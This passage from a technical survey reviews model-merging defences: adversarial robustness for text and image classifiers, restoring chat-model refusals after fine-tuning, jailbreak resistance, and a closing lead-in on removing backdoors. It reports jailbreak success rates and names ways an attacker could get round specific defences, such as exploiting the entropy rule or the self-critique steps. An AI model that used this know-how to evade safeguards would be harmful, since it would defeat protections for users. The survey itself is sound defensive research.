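The idea comes from work on images, where a classifier trained against one kind of attack usually stays vulnerable to others. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2023) uses three kinds of attack, each with a different limit on the change to an image. The $\ell_\infty$ limit lets an attacker change every pixel, but only slightly. The $\ell_1$ limit caps the sum of the changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot. The $\ell_2$ limit lies between them.

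Croce and colleagues trained a classifier against one of three kinds of attack ($\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$), fine-tuned copies of it against the other two, and averaged the weights in different proportions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, shifting the average from the $\ell_\infty$ model towards the $\ell_1$ model gradually reduced robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks and increased robustness to $\ell_1$ attacks. Some averages were more robust than the models they combined. The best model against $\ell_\infty$ attacks was 90% the $\ell_\infty$ model and 10% the $\ell_2$ model.

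The best averaged model classified 42.0% of images correctly under all three attacks, compared with 47.2% for a model trained on all three together. However, averaging lets the defender change the balance later without more training.

The best proportions also depended on the images. Croce and colleagues took eight ImageNet test sets, most of them with unusual images such as sketches or blurred photographs, and chose the proportions for each set using about 1,000 labelled examples. Average accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 60.0% for an ensemble of the four parent models. Using the same proportions for all eight sets gave 59.5%, slightly less than the ensemble but with a quarter of the computation. These images were not adversarial, but the result suggests that adjusting the proportions to the input could help.

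### How AdpMixup sets the proportions

Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, made this adjustment automatic. They freeze a pre-trained classifier's weights $\theta_0$ and train one adapter on clean text, $A_{\text{clean}}$, and another on attacked text, $A_{\text{adv}}$. For each input, the model then uses the weights

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \beta A_{\text{clean}} + (1-\beta)A_{\text{adv}}.$$

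The proportion $\beta$ should be close to 1 for clean text and close to 0 for attacked text. The model isn't told which kind it has received, so Nguyen and Le estimate this from the entropy of each adapter's answer,

$$H = -\sum_y p_y \log p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of label $y$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when all labels are equally likely. Nguyen and Le assume that the clean adapter will be unsure about attacked text, and the attack-trained adapter about clean text.

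They record the lowest and highest entropy of the clean adapter on 100 clean training texts. Nguyen and Le do the same for the attack-trained adapter on 100 attacked texts. Each new input gets two scores between these extremes:

$$\alpha_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\max_{\text{clean}} - H_{\text{clean}}}{\max_{\text{clean}} - \min_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{adv}} = \frac{H_{\text{adv}} - \min_{\text{adv}}}{\max_{\text{adv}} - \min_{\text{adv}}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha_{\text{clean}}+\alpha_{\text{adv}}}{2}.$$

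They describe the second score only in words, and the formula given here is the natural reading of their description.

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and both adapters had entropies between 0.05 and 0.65 on their training texts. Somebody swaps words in a positive review. The clean adapter now gives "positive" a probability of 0.30, which is an entropy of 0.61, while the attack-trained adapter gives it 0.95, an entropy of 0.20. Then

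$$\alpha_{\text{clean}} = \frac{0.65-0.61}{0.60} \approx 0.07, \qquad \alpha_{\text{adv}} = \frac{0.20-0.05}{0.60} \approx 0.25, \qquad \beta \approx 0.16.$$

The mixed model is therefore 16% clean adapter and 84% attack-trained adapter. If mixing the weights also mixed the log-odds of the two labels in these proportions, as in a linear model, the mixed model would give "positive" a probability of 0.91. The table also includes the original review and a stronger attack.

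| Review | Clean adapter: probability of right label | Attack-trained adapter: probability of right label | $\beta$ | Mixed model: probability of right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Attacked, clean adapter unsure | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Attacked, clean adapter confidently wrong | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The last row shows a weakness in the rule. Entropy measures only the clean adapter's confidence, so a confident mistake gives that adapter more influence. Programs like TextFooler stop as soon as the answer changes, when the classifier often still has low confidence, but an attacker who knew the rule could keep changing words until the clean adapter was confidently wrong.

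### Results against known attacks

Nguyen and Le tested BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters, on five tasks with two labels each. Two of the tasks are sentiment analysis. The other three are judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a sentence answers a question. TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and PSO attack the classifier by replacing words, while DeepWordBug and TextBugger mostly change characters. All six attacks have access to the classifier's predictions but not its weights.

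The table gives average accuracy on clean text, then on attacked text, when the training data included the same attack.

| Method | RoBERTa, word attacks | RoBERTa, character attacks | BERT, word attacks | BERT, character attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 91.7 / 49.7 | 91.7 / 59.3 | 84.0 / 50.0 | 84.0 / 50.6 |
| Attacked text only | 55.7 / 69.8 | 53.1 / 78.7 | 61.3 / 69.2 | 50.0 / 73.2 |
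| Adversarial training | 89.8 / 65.6 | 89.2 / 71.6 | 81.8 / 61.1 | 82.3 / 66.9 |
| Whole models averaged equally | 77.1 / 59.8 | 69.2 / 64.8 | 70.0 / 54.4 | 67.4 / 57.4 |
| Adapters averaged equally | 90.6 / 66.7 | 90.4 / 72.9 | 82.4 / 64.6 | 82.3 / 70.2 |
| AdpMixup | 91.6 / 71.4 | 91.8 / 76.6 | 83.2 / 66.4 | 83.1 / 71.0 |

AdpMixup beat adversarial training by 4 to 6 points on attacked text and 1 to 3 points on clean text. I-Guard mostly did worse than adversarial training on misspelt text. The 69.8% average reported for RoBERTa trained only on attacked text is probably a misprint, since the results for the individual tasks average 72.8%.

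Much of the gain comes from simply averaging the adapters. Averaging them in equal proportions beat adversarial training in every column for attacked text, and the entropy rule added another 4 to 5 points for RoBERTa but only 1 to 2 for BERT.

The adversarial training in the table combines clean and attacked texts. Nguyen and Le also compared AdpMixup with a stronger method, proposed by Si, Zhang and colleagues in 2020, that adds blends of training examples. On the sentence-pair task MRPC, both methods averaged 79.3% over clean text and text attacked with TextFooler. AdpMixup did 1.7 points better on texts attacked with PSO, which neither had trained on, but that is only about seven of the 408 test pairs.

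### Results against attacks missing from training

An attacker may use a program that the defender hasn't trained on. Here are RoBERTa's accuracies on attacked text when the training and test attacks differed:

| Method | Word attack to another word attack | Character attack to the other character attack | Word to character | Character to word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 49.7 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 49.7 |
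| Adversarial training | 60.4 | 65.8 | 62.6 | 56.1 |
| Adapters averaged equally | 64.7 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 61.0 |
| AdpMixup | 65.7 | 69.7 | 65.3 | 62.1 |

Robustness carried over to attacks not used in training, but less so when the attacks were less alike. Against word attacks, AdpMixup gained 22 points over the undefended model when it had trained on the same attack, 16 when it had trained on a different word attack, and 12 when it had trained on a character attack. Training on word attacks gained only 6 points against character attacks. In these tests, the entropy rule added at most 2 points to the equal average.

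The rule becomes more useful as the defender adds adapters. With $m$ known attacks, AdpMixup computes a separate proportion $\beta_l$ for each attack and averages the resulting weights:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m}\big[\beta_l A_{\text{clean}} + (1-\beta_l)A^{l}_{\text{adv}}\big].$$

With two attacks and proportions of 0.2 and 0.6, the clean adapter gets 40% of the weight, the first attack's adapter 40% and the second's 20%. When Nguyen and Le went from one known word attack to three, AdpMixup's accuracy on unseen word attacks rose from 65.7% to 69.1%, and its clean accuracy stayed at 91.6%. With equal averaging, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 59.8% on attacked text and from 90.6% to 76.4% on clean text. One likely reason is that, with three attacks, equal averaging gives the clean adapter only a quarter of the weight.

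The proportions may also help a defender identify an attack. Adapters trained on word attacks got more weight when the input came from a word attack, and likewise for character attacks.

### What the attack-trained adapter may have learned

Some of the detailed results are strange. On SST-2, the set of film-review sentences, about half the labels are positive, so guessing gives about 50%. These are the accuracies for BERT:

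| Attack | Clean adapter, attacked text | Attack-trained adapter, clean text | Attack-trained adapter, attacked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 40.2 | 19.3 | 82.6 |
| TextBugger | 50.9 | 23.2 | 76.6 |
| TextFooler | 52.5 | 23.6 | 68.6 |
| DeepWordBug | 40.3 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| PSO | 40.4 | 86.4 | 57.1 |
| BAE | 27.7 | 88.0 | 35.5 |

An adapter that gets only 19% of clean sentences right on a two-label task has learned to give the opposite answer, possibly because of how the training texts were made. An attack program searches for changes that make a classifier label a positive sentence as negative. If the training data consist mostly of successful attacks, then text that the original classifier labels negative usually has the training label "positive", and an adapter can fit the data by reversing the original classifier's answer.

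The ranking fits this explanation, since the adapters with the lowest accuracy on clean text had the highest accuracy on attacked text. The PSO and BAE adapters, which still classified clean text normally, did worst on attacked text. If the explanation is right, AdpMixup works partly by detecting likely attacks and reversing the answer. It reached 77.1% on PWWS texts but only 38.5% on BAE texts.

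Reversal could also explain some of the success against unseen attacks. If all the attack programs targeted similar classifiers trained on clean text, reversing those classifiers' answers would help against all of them. It would help much less against an attack on the mixed model, because that attack would search for texts that the mixed model gets wrong.

Nguyen and Le evidently didn't generate new attacked texts for each model, because a new attack on the PWWS adapter couldn't have raised its accuracy from 19.3% to 82.6%. The figures therefore measure only resistance to transfer attacks, as with I-Guard.

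### The cost of mixing for each input

AdpMixup needs little extra training or storage for each new attack because it adds only one small adapter. But to calculate the mixing proportions for one known attack, it must run the input through the clean adapter and the attack-trained adapter, and then run the mixed model for the answer. This takes three passes, or $m+2$ for $m$ attacks, compared with one pass for an equal average.

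AdpMixup runs each adapter separately before mixing their weights, so it gives up the usual saving from averaging weights. An ordinary ensemble could combine the adapters' predictions in the proportions $\beta$ and $1-\beta$ using $m+1$ passes, one fewer than AdpMixup. In a linear model, it would give the same scores. Nguyen and Le didn't test such an ensemble, so it is unclear whether mixing the weights has any advantage over combining the predictions.

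The paper suggests a shortcut, using all the adapters only if the clean adapter's proportion falls below a threshold. In a simulation with RoBERTa, where 15% of 1,000 inputs were attacked, a threshold of 0.4 meant using all the adapters for at most about 30% of inputs. But the shortcut missed a quarter of the attacked texts, and overall accuracy fell from 88.3% to 85.6%. Based on the averages for word attacks, an undefended model would score about 85.4% on the same mixture ($0.85\times91.7+0.15\times49.7$), so the shortcut may remove nearly all of the benefit.

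### Mixup Model Merge: random proportions

Zhou, Chang and Wu (2025), in *Mixup Model Merge*, applied a related idea to much larger models, but chose the proportions at random. They merge two fine-tuned models as

$$\theta = \lambda\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\theta_2, \qquad \lambda\sim\mathrm{Beta}(a,a).$$

The draw tends to favour one model heavily when $a$ is below 1 and to give more equal proportions when $a$ is above 1. The draw happens once, before anyone uses the model, so an attacker still faces a fixed set of weights.

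Zhou and colleagues merged pairs of models from a set of three 13-billion-parameter models, fine-tuned from Llama 2 for following instructions, mathematics and programming. None of the three had adversarial training. They tested each merged model on sentiment and grammar classification, using attacks that changed the task instruction. StressTest added irrelevant sentences, DeepWordBug misspelt words, and BERTAttack replaced words with similar ones.

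The measure is the share of its original score that a model loses under attack, so lower is better. The table compares random proportions with ordinary task arithmetic on this measure, averaged over three pairs of models and two tasks.

| Attack | Score lost, ordinary merge | Score lost, random proportions | Cases improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| StressTest | 43.5% | 20.1% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepWordBug | 30.7% | 34.9% | 2 of 6 |
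| BERTAttack | 24.1% | 15.0% | 4 of 6 |

Random proportions helped in 11 of 18 cases, which is weak evidence that they improve robustness in general. Two thirds of the improvement on StressTest comes from one case, the grammar score of the mathematics and programming merge, where the loss fell from 98.5% to 6.4%.

Some of the ordinary merges also performed poorly even without an attack. The instruction and programming merge got only 10.6% of sentiment labels right on a two-label task, while a random draw raised this to 73.2%. Scores on unattacked text also vary between experiments for the same merge. The ordinary mathematics and programming merge scored 45.5 on grammar in the StressTest and BERTAttack experiments but 72.9 in the DeepWordBug one.

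The simplest explanation is that trying other proportions sometimes produces a better merge. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that getting a satisfactory one may take several attempts. A systematic search over the proportions would probably work just as well, and would make it easier to tell whether robustness had improved or only ordinary performance.

### Keeping the changes that don't conflict

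Dong, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Tug-of-War No More*, found that adding the task vectors of a normally trained and a robust model using one proportion for the whole model produced an almost linear trade-off, in which each gain in robustness lowered clean accuracy by a roughly proportional amount. They therefore scale each weight's change separately. The details and figures below come from Papernotes' summary of their paper.

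The method works on the part of CLIP, a vision-language model, that processes images. For each weight, it measures the size of the gradient on clean images, $g_{\text{nat}}$, and on attacked images, $g_{\text{rob}}$, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With $\tau_{\text{nat}}$ and $\tau_{\text{rob}}$ for the two task vectors, the merged weights are

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda(1-g_{\text{rob}})^{\kappa}\odot\tau_{\text{nat}} + (1-\lambda)(1-g_{\text{nat}})^{\kappa}\odot\tau_{\text{rob}}.$$

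The more a weight matters on attacked images, the less the merge keeps of the change that normal training made to it. With $\kappa=2$, the merge keeps 1% of that change for a weight with $g_{\text{rob}}=0.9$ and 81% for one with $g_{\text{rob}}=0.1$, before multiplying by $\lambda$. The full method also measures the gradients at several nearby settings of the weights and gives more influence to fragile predictions.

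Dong and colleagues tested the merged models with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks on image classifiers. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets. PMG is the adversarial fine-tuning method that produced the robust parent.

| Model | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| PMG | 64.46 | 45.74 |
| Plain addition of task vectors | 66.57 | 44.54 |
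| Addition with gradient masks | 67.78 | 45.69 |
| Full method | 69.24 | 47.65 |

The full method scored 2.7 points higher than plain addition on clean images and 3.1 points higher on attacked ones. It was also 1.9 points more robust than PMG, which fits Croce and colleagues' finding that an averaged model can be more robust than the models it combines. The method did best when the attacker could change pixels by up to 4/255.

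AutoAttack normally runs against the model under test, so this is a stricter test than AdpMixup's fixed texts. But all the attacks made small changes to pixels, so the results are little evidence about defending against misspellings or jailbreaks.

### What mixing depends on

A merge meant to pass on robustness needs a robust parent. No experiment here varied the parent's robustness alone, but comparing the methods suggests that it matters. AdpMixup and the two image methods used parents trained on attacks and improved fairly consistently, whereas Mixup Model Merge had no such parent and improved in only some cases. Making the robust parent can also require the most computation. Croce and colleagues note that a few rounds of adversarial fine-tuning don't work well on an ordinary image classifier, so they started from one that was already robust.

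The parents also shared a base in all four methods, so none of the experiments tests what happens without one. Nguyen and Le's results suggest that a common base isn't enough for merging to work well. Both their whole models and their adapters started from the same pre-trained weights, yet clean accuracy was 12 to 21 points lower when they averaged whole models than when they averaged adapters. They attribute the gap to the whole models having moved too far apart. *DisTaC* (2025) finds that merging in general also suffers when the task vectors have very different lengths or the parents have low confidence in their answers. A defender could check for both problems before merging an ordinary model with a robust one.

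Nguyen and Le tested AdpMixup on unseen attacks, so how closely an attack must resemble the training attacks is the best-tested condition. But all six of their attack programs make local changes to words or characters. Nobody has tested AdpMixup on text that an attacker has completely rewritten, and the entropy rule may not flag such text as unusual.

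## Merging a critic or a safer model into a chat model: Gallego, 2024, and successors

AdpMixup gets its robustness from merging in a model trained on attacks. A chat model can instead be merged with a model that judges answers well or reliably refuses harmful requests. Gallego (2024), in *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks*, merged chat models with critics and had the merged models revise their own replies. This cut the success rate of known jailbreaks to 21% on one model and zero on another, but merging without the revision hardly helped.

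Later methods merge a fine-tuned model with a safer one to restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. They work well on plainly harmful requests. The limited evidence on jailbreaks suggests that a merged model mostly keeps the weaknesses of the model it came from.

### Gallego's critic merge

Gallego used two chat models, Mistral 7B Instruct and the larger Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The critics came from Prometheus 2, a family of models fine-tuned from Mistral's models to judge answers against stated criteria. With $\theta_b$ for the chat model's weights, the merge is

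$$\theta_m = \alpha\,\theta_b + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{critic}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

The full procedure then has four steps:

1. The merged model answers the prompt, which may contain a jailbreak.
2. The same model lists what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer.
3. It rewrites the answer in the light of that critique, and the user gets only the rewritten version.
4. To avoid generating three texts for every prompt, Gallego collects original and rewritten answers to 468 harmful prompts and trains the model to prefer the rewritten ones.

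Only the merge and step 4 change the weights. Step 4 uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{p_0(y_r\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_o\mid x)}{p_0(y_o\mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over the prompts $x$. Here $y_o$ is the original answer, $y_r$ the rewritten one, $p_0$ the model before this training, $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant that controls how far the model may move. The loss falls when the rewritten answer becomes more likely relative to the original one.

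### How much of the gain came from merging

Gallego took harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and put jailbreak prompts from internet forums in front of them. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged the answers. These are attack success rates in per cent before the training in step 4:

| Procedure | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no rewriting | 91 | 70 |
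| Merged model, no rewriting | 88 | 79 |
| Original model rewrites after its own critique | 79 | 10 |
| Original model rewrites after a separate critic's critique | 54 | 4 |
| Merged model rewrites after its own critique | 21 | 0 |

Merging alone lowered the rate by 3 points on Mistral but raised it by 9 on Mixtral, although Gallego writes that the merged models are more robust even without rewriting. Merging made a large difference only when the model also revised its answers, and mainly on Mistral, the smaller model, where the rate fell from 79% to 21%. Mixtral could already repair most of its answers without merging.

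The merged model did better than the original model with a separate critic, which is odd because the separate critic should have been the better judge. This is probably because the original model still wrote the revision. In one of Gallego's examples, both versions of Mixtral first agree to help with hacking. The original model then revises its advice into a hypothetical scenario that still describes the method, while the merged model suggests a course in ethical hacking. Gallego doesn't report a test in which the critic carries out all three steps alone, which would have shown whether merging was necessary.

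Training on the rewritten answers had the largest effect, and worked almost as well without the merge. Gallego could afford it only for the 7B model:

| Model after training | Same jailbreaks as in training | New jailbreaks | Attack with a worked example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Merged Mistral 7B | 2 | 2 | 2 |

AdvBench has 520 requests, so training on 468 leaves 52 for testing. Unless Gallego tested each with several jailbreaks, the 4-point gap on new jailbreaks amounts to about two requests. Even so, the result for unmerged Mistral is striking, because most of its revised answers were probably still harmful. DPO needs only a contrast between two answers, so a slightly less harmful revision may have been enough.

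All the jailbreaks were fixed texts that people had written for other models. Gallego names automatically generated jailbreaks as future work. The jailbreak stays in the conversation while the model criticises and rewrites its answer, so an attacker who knew the procedure could try to influence those steps too.

### Whether merged chat models keep their abilities

On six general benchmarks, merging raised Mistral's average score from 55.0 to 60.6 and left Mixtral's almost unchanged, at 72.7 and 72.8. Most of Mistral's gain came from school maths (GSM8K), where its score rose from 14.3 to 35.4. Training as a critic probably doesn't explain this jump, but a critic built on a later, stronger version of Mistral Instruct could, and Gallego doesn't specify the version. Gallego also benchmarked the merged models only before DPO training, the step most likely to make them refuse too much.

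Two successful merges are weak evidence of how merging usually turns out. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) merged random subsets of 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged accuracy over 16 benchmarks. The table shows how often the merged model beat the base model and the average change in accuracy, in points.

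| Models merged | Task arithmetic | TIES | Iso-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merge) | 25%, −1.11 | 25%, −1.11 | 25%, −1.11 |
| 2 | 49%, −0.02 | 78%, +0.11 | 33%, −0.47 |
| 6 | 100%, +0.74 | 87%, +0.18 | 12%, −1.97 |
| 12 | 100%, +1.02 | 75%, +0.13 | 0%, −5.36 |

Iso-C, a newer method, evens out the strength of the different directions in the combined task vector. It moved the weights much further from the base model than task arithmetic did, and Hitit and colleagues think this is why it lost accuracy.

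With task arithmetic, merging two models, the usual number in a defence, was about as likely to lower general ability as to raise it, and the average change was negligible. This is only limited reassurance, because a merge can score well by staying close to the base model. Three quarters of the fine-tuned models were worse than their base, so cancelling some of their changes would raise the average score even if it also erased their specialised skills.

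Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic usually beat the best single fine-tuned model in three of the four families. That comparison seems to contain an error, because in the same table 44% of the individual fine-tuned models beat the supposed best one, which is impossible.

Merging caused less trouble when the parent models had clearly separate roles. When Hitit and colleagues merged maths and medical models, the result did nearly as well in each field as a merge of models from that field alone. Dai and colleagues' merge of maths and medical models had lost several points, but they compared it with the individual specialist models, which is a harder standard.

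### Merging a fine-tuned model with its earlier self

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3 8B answered none of AdvBench's harmful requests before it was fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors, and 30% afterwards. They repaired its refusals by averaging the two models' parameters, with a share of $\lambda$ for the fine-tuned model and $1-\lambda$ for the original chat model.

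This is equivalent to multiplying the task vector by $\lambda$. The method needs no safety data or further training. It works if moving the weights only part of the way to the fine-tuned model gives most of the new skill with less of the damage.

Farn and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that did best on the task's validation data. The table gives scores for the chat model, the fine-tuned model and the merge, in that order. The harmful answers are responses to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 plainly harmful requests.

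| Model and task | Task score | Harmful answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 61.3 / 67.8 / 69.2 | 1.2 / 12.4 / 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, medical advice | 52.4 / 57.1 / 57.4 | 1.2 / 38.9 / 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, programming | 71.6 / 74.2 / 75.3 | 1.2 / 11.7 / 4.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, use of tools | 89.8 / 89.9 / 92.7 | 1.2 / 3.5 / 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 24.2 / 65.9 / 67.0 | 9.1 / 17.9 / 12.3 |
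| Qwen2.5 7B, medical advice | 52.7 / 57.5 / 57.2 | 9.1 / 12.4 / 11.1 |

Across three models and four tasks, merging reduced harmful answers in 10 of 12 cases and improved the task score in 9, with very small losses in the other three. Merging also restored most of Llama's ability to follow detailed instructions, which fine-tuning had damaged. But it only partly restored refusals, and Llama still gave two to five times as many harmful answers as before fine-tuning.

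Farn and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by task score alone. This may explain why the merging methods differed so much in safety in the medical results for Llama, despite similar task scores. Linear merging left 4% of answers harmful, DARE left 23%, and SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, left 24%. A defender who also measured harmful answers on validation data could avoid the worse settings.

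The method also assumes that the earlier model was safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) examines merges of chat models with the pre-trained models they were built from, which had no safety training. As the pre-trained model's share increased, scores on a test of toxic language fell towards that model's level.

### How SafeMERGE chooses layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, merge only the parts of a fine-tuned model that seem to have drifted from safe behaviour. They merge these parts with those of a safe model, which they make by fine-tuning the chat model on up to 2,500 examples from a public safety dataset. Both models use LoRA adapters on the same attention matrices.

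For each of these matrices, $V$ is the chat model's weights minus the pre-trained model's, so it records what the developers' later training changed. With $\Delta W_f$ for the update from fine-tuning, the test is

$$C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}, \qquad \rho = \cos(\Delta W_f,\; C\,\Delta W_f),$$

where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. The cosine treats each matrix as one long list of numbers. It is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. If $\rho$ is below a threshold $\tau$, SafeMERGE replaces the update with

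$$\alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s,$$

where $\Delta W_s$ is the safe model's update to the same matrix. Otherwise, it leaves the update alone. The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, with $\alpha$ at 0.7 or 0.8, so the safe model contributed only 20 to 30% even where SafeMERGE intervened. It merged 28 or 29 of 64 matrices in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models.

Suppose a matrix has one input and two outputs, and safety training increased its first weight by 2 and left the second unchanged. Then $V = (2,0)^{\top}$, and multiplying a vector by $C$ doubles its first entry and sets its second to zero.

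| Update from fine-tuning | After multiplying by $C$ | $\rho$ | Result at $\tau = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (6, 0) | 0.95 | kept |
| (1, 3) | (2, 0) | 0.32 | merged |
| (−3, −1) | (−6, 0) | 0.95 | kept |

The third update reverses the safety training, yet it passes the test just as the first does. Changing the sign of an update changes the sign of both lists in the cosine, so $\rho$ stays the same. Djuhera and colleagues say the test catches updates that are unrelated or opposed to the safety direction, but their formula can catch only the unrelated ones.

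### What SafeMERGE restored

The test may still be useful in practice. The table gives task accuracy, then the percentage of harmful answers to DirectHarm, another set of plainly harmful requests. The tasks are GSM8K and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. "Safety data added" means mixing 2,500 safety examples into the fine-tuning data. "Whole-model merge" is Djuhera and colleagues' version of Farn and colleagues' method.

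| Model and task | Chat model | Fine-tuned | Safety data added | Whole-model merge | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, maths | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 26.0 / 7.5 | 25.9 / 9.5 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 55.2 / 5.0 | 72.6 / 12.5 | 71.2 / 12.2 | 64.5 / 8.1 | 72.2 / 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.4 / 12.5 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 74.4 / 11.3 | 78.8 / 23.5 | 78.5 / 11.8 | 77.4 / 14.2 | 79.0 / 9.1 |
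| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 77.8 / 12.5 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 78.4 / 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medicine | 73.2 / 14.2 | 78.8 / 20.2 | 79.2 / 13.1 | 77.6 / 14.9 | 79.5 / 11.1 |

SafeMERGE kept nearly all the accuracy gained in fine-tuning and made four of the six models safer than the chat models they came from. The extra safety must come from the safe model, which was trained on data not used to train the chat model. On Llama 3.1, for example, only 6.3% of the safe model's answers were harmful.

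The comparison with whole-model merging is therefore uneven, since Farn and colleagues use no safety data. Djuhera and colleagues also write their version of whole-model merging as the fine-tuned weights plus half the chat model's weights. Taken literally, this formula would make the merged weights about one and a half times the right size, so their code presumably did something else. Mixing safety data into the training is the fairer comparison, and SafeMERGE mostly beats it by 2 to 4 points.

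It is less clear that the layer test is responsible for the improvement. Merging only eight matrices already reduced harmful answers substantially, and no experiment merged a random selection of the same size. Djuhera and colleagues tried choosing matrices by distance instead of angle, which cut Llama 3.1's maths accuracy to 42.1%. But that is more than 30 points below the chat model's accuracy before any fine-tuning, so choosing the wrong matrices probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

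Neither group tested over-refusal, which merging with a model trained on refusals could increase.

### Restored refusals and resistance to jailbreaks

Farn et al. and Djuhera et al. measured only whether a model refuses openly stated harmful requests, and both say they left out jailbreaks. Gallego tested jailbreaks, but only fixed ones.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, tested the same merged models on plain harmful requests and on jailbreaks. In one experiment, they added a maths task vector to five chat models at 0.6 of full strength. They gave each merged model 400 plain harmful requests, re-ran the suffix attack GCG against it on 50 of them, and tried a set of well-known jailbreak prompts on the same 50. An answer counted as harmful only if two classifiers both judged it harmful. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

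| Model with maths added | Plain requests | GCG, re-run | Known jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 28 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14 | 10 | 70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 12 | 22–24 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14 | 32 | 14 |

Gemma was the safest model on plain requests but among the easiest to jailbreak. GCG almost never worked on it, while simple prompts from the internet worked most of the time.

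These weaknesses mostly existed before the merge, when the known jailbreak prompts already succeeded 64% of the time on Gemma and 76% on the smaller Qwen model. The larger Qwen model became easier to jailbreak after merging, from 54% to 70%, but that is a difference of eight requests. Ma and colleagues connect the gap between plain requests and jailbreaks to earlier findings that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If so, safety training does little to stop an attack that gets the model past those tokens.

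They also tested a method related to SafeMERGE. They merged Qwen2.5 7B with an uncensored version of itself, then removed the uncensored model's changes from 57 of 339 layers.

| Qwen2.5 7B | Plain requests | GCG, re-run | Known jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.5 | 48 | 76 |
| Merged with the uncensored model | 46.0 | 54 | 72 |
| Same merge, selected layers removed | 16.5 | 24 | 74 |

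Removing the layers fully restored refusals of plain requests but did not help against the known jailbreak prompts. GCG succeeded much less often, but Ma and colleagues suspect that this was only because the missing layers made its short search harder. They argue that a merge is unlikely to be twice as robust as the model it came from. This is partly an assumption, since Croce and colleagues found that averaging some image classifiers produced models somewhat more robust than their parents. The lack of improvement on known prompts is better evidence that the model was still weak.

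Ma and colleagues did not test SafeMERGE as published. They deleted layers instead of merging them with a safe model, and they chose layers whose changes lay mostly inside the safety directions, whereas SafeMERGE picks those whose changes lie mostly outside. They had estimated these directions by subtracting the weights of a model whose refusals had been deliberately removed. Even so, their measure missed another uncensored model, made by ordinary fine-tuning. That model answered 63% of harmful requests, but only 0.1% of the change in its weights lay in the safety directions, about the same as for the maths model. Inspecting the weights therefore cannot replace testing the merged model with harmful questions.

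The most useful missing experiment would be to re-run GCG and a prompt-rewriting attack such as PAIR on a chat model, its fine-tuned version and the repaired merge. If the merge resisted these attacks no better than the original chat model, the method would have repaired the damage from fine-tuning without adding protection against jailbreaks. Defences made for single models may not provide that protection, since *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that such defences gave only limited protection against weaknesses shared by a family of merged models.

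## Merging to remove a backdoor: Arora and colleagues, 2024

Merging alone did little against jailbreaks, and models from the same base may share the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Merging is better suited to removing a backdoor, because an attacker has usually planted it in only one of the models. Averaging that model's weights with those of other models weakens the hidden behaviour but preserves the abilities they all share.

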